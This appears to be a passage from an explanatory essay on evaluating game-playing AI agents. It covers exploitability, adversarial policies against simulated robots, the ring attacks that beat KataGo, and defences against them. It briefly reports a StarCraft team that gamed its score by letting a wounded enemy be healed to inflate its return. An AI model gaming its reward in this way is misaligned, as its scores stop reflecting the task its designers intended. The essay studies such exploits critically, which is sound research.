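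The opponents may also be similar to one another, even when there are many of them. SMAC-Hard's scripts all come from one process, in which language models receive the same description of the battle, so the scripts may share patterns that a team can exploit. Learned opponents can have the same problem if similar algorithms produce them. A simple check would be to test the team against a few scripts that were written by human StarCraft players and kept out of training.

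New opponents also don't fix a flaw in the score, such as the one that led earlier StarCraft teams to let enemy shields grow back. In Michalski and colleagues' copy of MMM2, the trained team killed the enemy medic last. It stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the medic could heal them, and its average return reached 24.63, above the normal 20.

The most serious gap is that a fixed set of opponents contains only the strategies that a person or program put there. The self-play Smash Bros. agent had beaten ranked tournament players, who were surely more varied than a handful of scripts, but it could not counter a player who crouched at the edge of the stage.

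## Training an opponent to find the weakness

The tournament player who crouched at the edge of the stage found the Smash Bros. agent's weakness by experiment. A program trained only to beat an agent can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly, because it can play that agent millions of times. Electronic Arts trained such a program against a scripted goalie. Other researchers have trained them against opponents that had themselves learned to play, including one far stronger than any human professional.

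### Estimating exploitability

A player's exploitability depends on the opponent best suited to beating it. In a small game, a computer can find that opponent exactly by working through every position. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with about 10^14 decision points, and Go has about 10^170. For large games, they estimate exploitability in three steps:

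1. Freeze the agent so that it stops learning.
2. Train a second agent against it, with reward only for the result.
3. Report how well the second agent does.

Step 2 uses ordinary reinforcement learning, as training against a scripted opponent would. The second agent also looks ahead before each move, using the frozen agent's policy to predict how that agent will reply.

This gives a lower bound on the weakness. Let μ be the frozen policy and ν̂ the opponent that training found. The best possible opponent does at least as well against μ as ν̂ does, so

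V* − V(μ, ν̂) ≤ Expl(μ).

Suppose a win at Go counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players swap colours so that V* is 0. If the trained opponent wins 97% of its games, the frozen agent averages −0.94, and its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. If the trained opponent wins only 3%, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because the agent may be sound or the opponent's training may have missed its weakness.

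Timbers and colleagues checked how much their method misses by testing it in games where a player's exploitability is already known. In Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, a neural network found 86% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random. In a simplified Texas hold'em, the method found 99% for a random player but only 69% for one that always calls, matching every bet and never raising or folding. A player that always calls is very simple, so a method that misses nearly a third of its weakness could easily miss a subtle flaw in a strong player.

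An older method with built-in poker knowledge did the reverse, finding 99% of the calling player's exploitability and 65% of the random player's, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for game situations in which the agent plays badly instead of training an opponent.

### Good partners, poor strangers

An agent's dependence on its opponent sometimes shows up without any search for a weakness. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a grid. Each agent saw only the area around it and earned a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sent the other to a new starting place. The researchers trained several pairs, changing only the random seed. They then matched player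 1 from each pair with player 2 from every pair and averaged the combined score over 100 games.

Let D be the average score of agents that trained together and O the average for agents that trained in different pairs. The researchers call the effect joint-policy correlation, and measure the loss as

R = (D − O) / D.

| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
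| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The loss almost disappears in the last two games, presumably because the agents have little need to respond to each other. In laser tag, an agent could train for a long time and reach a good score but still learn mainly how to play with one partner.

However, the combined score is a slightly awkward measure of skill in laser tag. The rules as described take no points from the player who is hit, so agents that trained together may have learned to hit each other often, which raises both scores. Agents that trained separately might score less because they aim badly, but also because they meet less often.

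Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, much as SMAC-Hard mixes its scripts. On the largest map, agents trained this way scored slightly lower with partners they had trained with (18.72) but nearly three times as high with partners they had not (15.90), so the loss fell to 15.0%.

### Winning by lying down

Agents trained separately by the same method are not trained to find each other's weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained opponents, called adversaries, to do this. Their targets, called victims, were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and received a reward only at the end of each game. The victim no longer learned during this training, and the adversaries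 could observe its actions but not the inside of its network.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid blocks the way. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. As expected, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. But it beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

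A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the runner wasn't simply confused by anything unfamiliar. But in a penalty shootout, a random or limp goalkeeper won as many as 30% to 50%, which makes the shootout adversary's wins less impressive. Without this comparison, a reader might have credited all of those wins to a clever attack.

The method also had mixed results in sumo wrestling, where an adversary loses as soon as it falls. One adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. They did poorly against four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions for an adversary to manipulate.

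Further training against the adversary cut its win rate against the runner to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. When the runner trained against both, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% in the same set of tests. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because the retrained runners no longer fell over at the mere sight of an opponent.

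### Beating KataGo with bad Go

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, which might have explained their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo learned by playing itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

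KataGo also looks ahead before moving. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own turns in games against KataGo. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

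The earliest adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo didn't search. KataGo had trained under those rules, but the exploit still looks more like a technicality than a weakness at Go. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about when to pass, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

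They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

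Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a stronger Go player than KataGo, though a training run that small could in principle have produced one. The adversary wins only because KataGo misjudges a kind of position that people can handle.

The adversary had learned a plan rather than memorised a sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied its games and used the same plan, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

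The Go results are strong evidence that neither self-play nor a very high rating rules out a glaring weakness. An idealised form of self-play leads to unexploitable play, and real self-play should remove any trick the program often stumbles on. But if both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to attack one, and KataGo can play an enormous number of games without ever losing one because of the mistake.

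### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and brought its win rate back up to 47% with KataGo using 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring.

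Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

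| Frozen program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries and amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Some of the defences clearly made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. A win rate of 42% also gives no positive lower bound under the formula above, but an adversary that relies on such poor Go shouldn't win nearly that often against a strong player.

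All but one of the adversaries in the table attack rings. The exception, which produced the 91% result, gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rules then forbid the recapture KataGo needs. The vision transformer also lost to a ring attack, so convolutional networks are probably not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents of its own strength may never explore these positions.

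The nine rounds also show that a failed attempt to find a weakness can make a defence look better than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did rather poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. The round-nine adversary then beat every version, including those three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

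Defending against a fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster ways to find attacks could allow training against many more. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

### Why one rating can hide a cycle

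The Go results also form a loop. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating per player can describe this. In the Elo system, which chess and Go players use, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The predicted chance that A beats B is above one half exactly when R_A is higher than R_B. Ratings therefore can't represent a loop in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because R_A would have to be above R_B, R_B above R_C and R_C above R_A. If each player wins 90% of its games against the next player in the loop, and all pairs play equally often, the best-fitting ratings are all equal and wrongly predict an even match for every pair.

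Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If they were based only on matches between the adversary and KataGo, the adversary's 97% win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo. In a pool made up mostly of ordinary players, KataGo's losses to the adversary would hardly affect its overall results. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier argument that games like Go should have fewer loops at high skill levels. That may be true when all the players are trying to play well, but the adversary isn't.

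A match between two players can be just as uninformative. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues played a standard learning agent, A2C, against a nearly perfect player, and A2C lost 0.72 chips per game. The best opponent for beating A2C would have won 2.39 chips per game, averaged over the two seats. By that measure, A2C was slightly easier to exploit than a player that acts at random. The match didn't reveal this because the nearly perfect player plays safely and doesn't specifically target its opponent's mistakes.

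Some recent competitions still rely on ratings. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had AI agents write and revise game-playing programs, then rated the programs against frozen pools of human-written ones in 12 games. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took first place in six. A first-place program has a higher rating than every human-written program in the pool, but it could still lose to some of them. The published rating is the highest that any version reached. In a resource game called Dorado, a program by the model GLM-5.3 climbed from rank 41 to rank 2, but some revisions along the way fell to ranks 43 and 46. Keeping the best version is sensible in a competition, but the final rating doesn't show how unreliable the revisions were.

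### Scoring each decision

In a game small enough to solve, researchers can compare every decision with a known standard instead of waiting for an opponent to expose the bad ones. Kingston, Singh and Blair did this in *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) with three fairly small language models, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, which included card, dice and board games, against opponents ranging from a program that always bets to one that plays almost perfectly. For each decision, the researchers computed what a nearly unexploitable player would do.

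In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where that reference player changes its action with the situation, the language model's action never changed. In those cases the model played much like a one-button player in Atari, even though it had a full description of the game. A model that always bets will still win some hands, so its win rate wouldn't necessarily reveal that it ignores the situation.

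The result applies to one prompt and to settings where a model always gives its most likely answer. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to 5, out of a slightly larger set of 46. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model that picks at random also changes its action.

Kingston and colleagues also asked the models what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on an action that made sense given the stated belief, compared with the 36% to 38% expected from choosing blindly. The action and the belief came from separate questions, so a model may have acted on a belief other than the one it stated.

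Measuring players against perfect play also has a drawback. A player scores worse for departing from safe play to exploit a weak opponent, such as by always playing paper against one that favours rock, even though that may have been the best decision in that match.

Another approach is to follow how decisions change with practice. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, had people and language-model agents play three games repeatedly. One was a small version of Othello, where beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, although this often leaves them with fewer good moves later. The researchers picked out the positions where the tempting move was clearly poor and counted how often a player chose something better:

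trap avoidance = trap positions where the player beat the tempting move / all trap positions.

People shifted fairly steadily from tempting moves to ones that helped later in the game. The agents, which were designed to learn from their earlier games, often improved for a while and then slipped back. A few lucky games could explain a rising win rate more easily than a steady rise in trap avoidance. The measure depends on which tempting move the researchers chose, so it can miss players who fall for something else.

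### Is exploitability too strict a standard?

Every strong player probably has some losing line, and exploitability is the same for a chess player with one such line and one who always resigns. Comparing KataGo with people is also unfair in one respect, because a person who loses to a strange trick will usually look out for it next time, whereas KataGo's network stays frozen. Nobody can play millions of games against a grandmaster who doesn't learn from them, so nobody knows how exploitable grandmasters are.

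This is a good reason not to treat exploitability as a pass-or-fail test. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness. Tseng and colleagues use that measure and also check whether the player makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and whether extra thinking time helps it avoid them.

KataGo also does badly by these more lenient standards. An adversary beat the December 2023 version after training with 6% as much computing as that version had used, and experts can carry out several of the attacks by hand. According to Tseng and colleagues, novices can easily be taught to defend against ring attacks. These weaknesses are much more serious than one obscure losing line in a grandmaster's opening.

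The strictest view is in the title of a forum essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It seems too strong if "superhuman" means able to beat the best people in normal games. A more useful question, also in the essay, is whether KataGo has a couple of bugs that more training could remove or a huge number of errors that new adversaries would keep finding. The later attacks don't fit either description well. Most of them target the same kind of ring, but each repair has covered only some of its forms, and the trick with the two gifted stones doesn't involve rings at all. KataGo seems to lack a general understanding of something that amateurs learn easily, while playing the rest of the game better than anyone.
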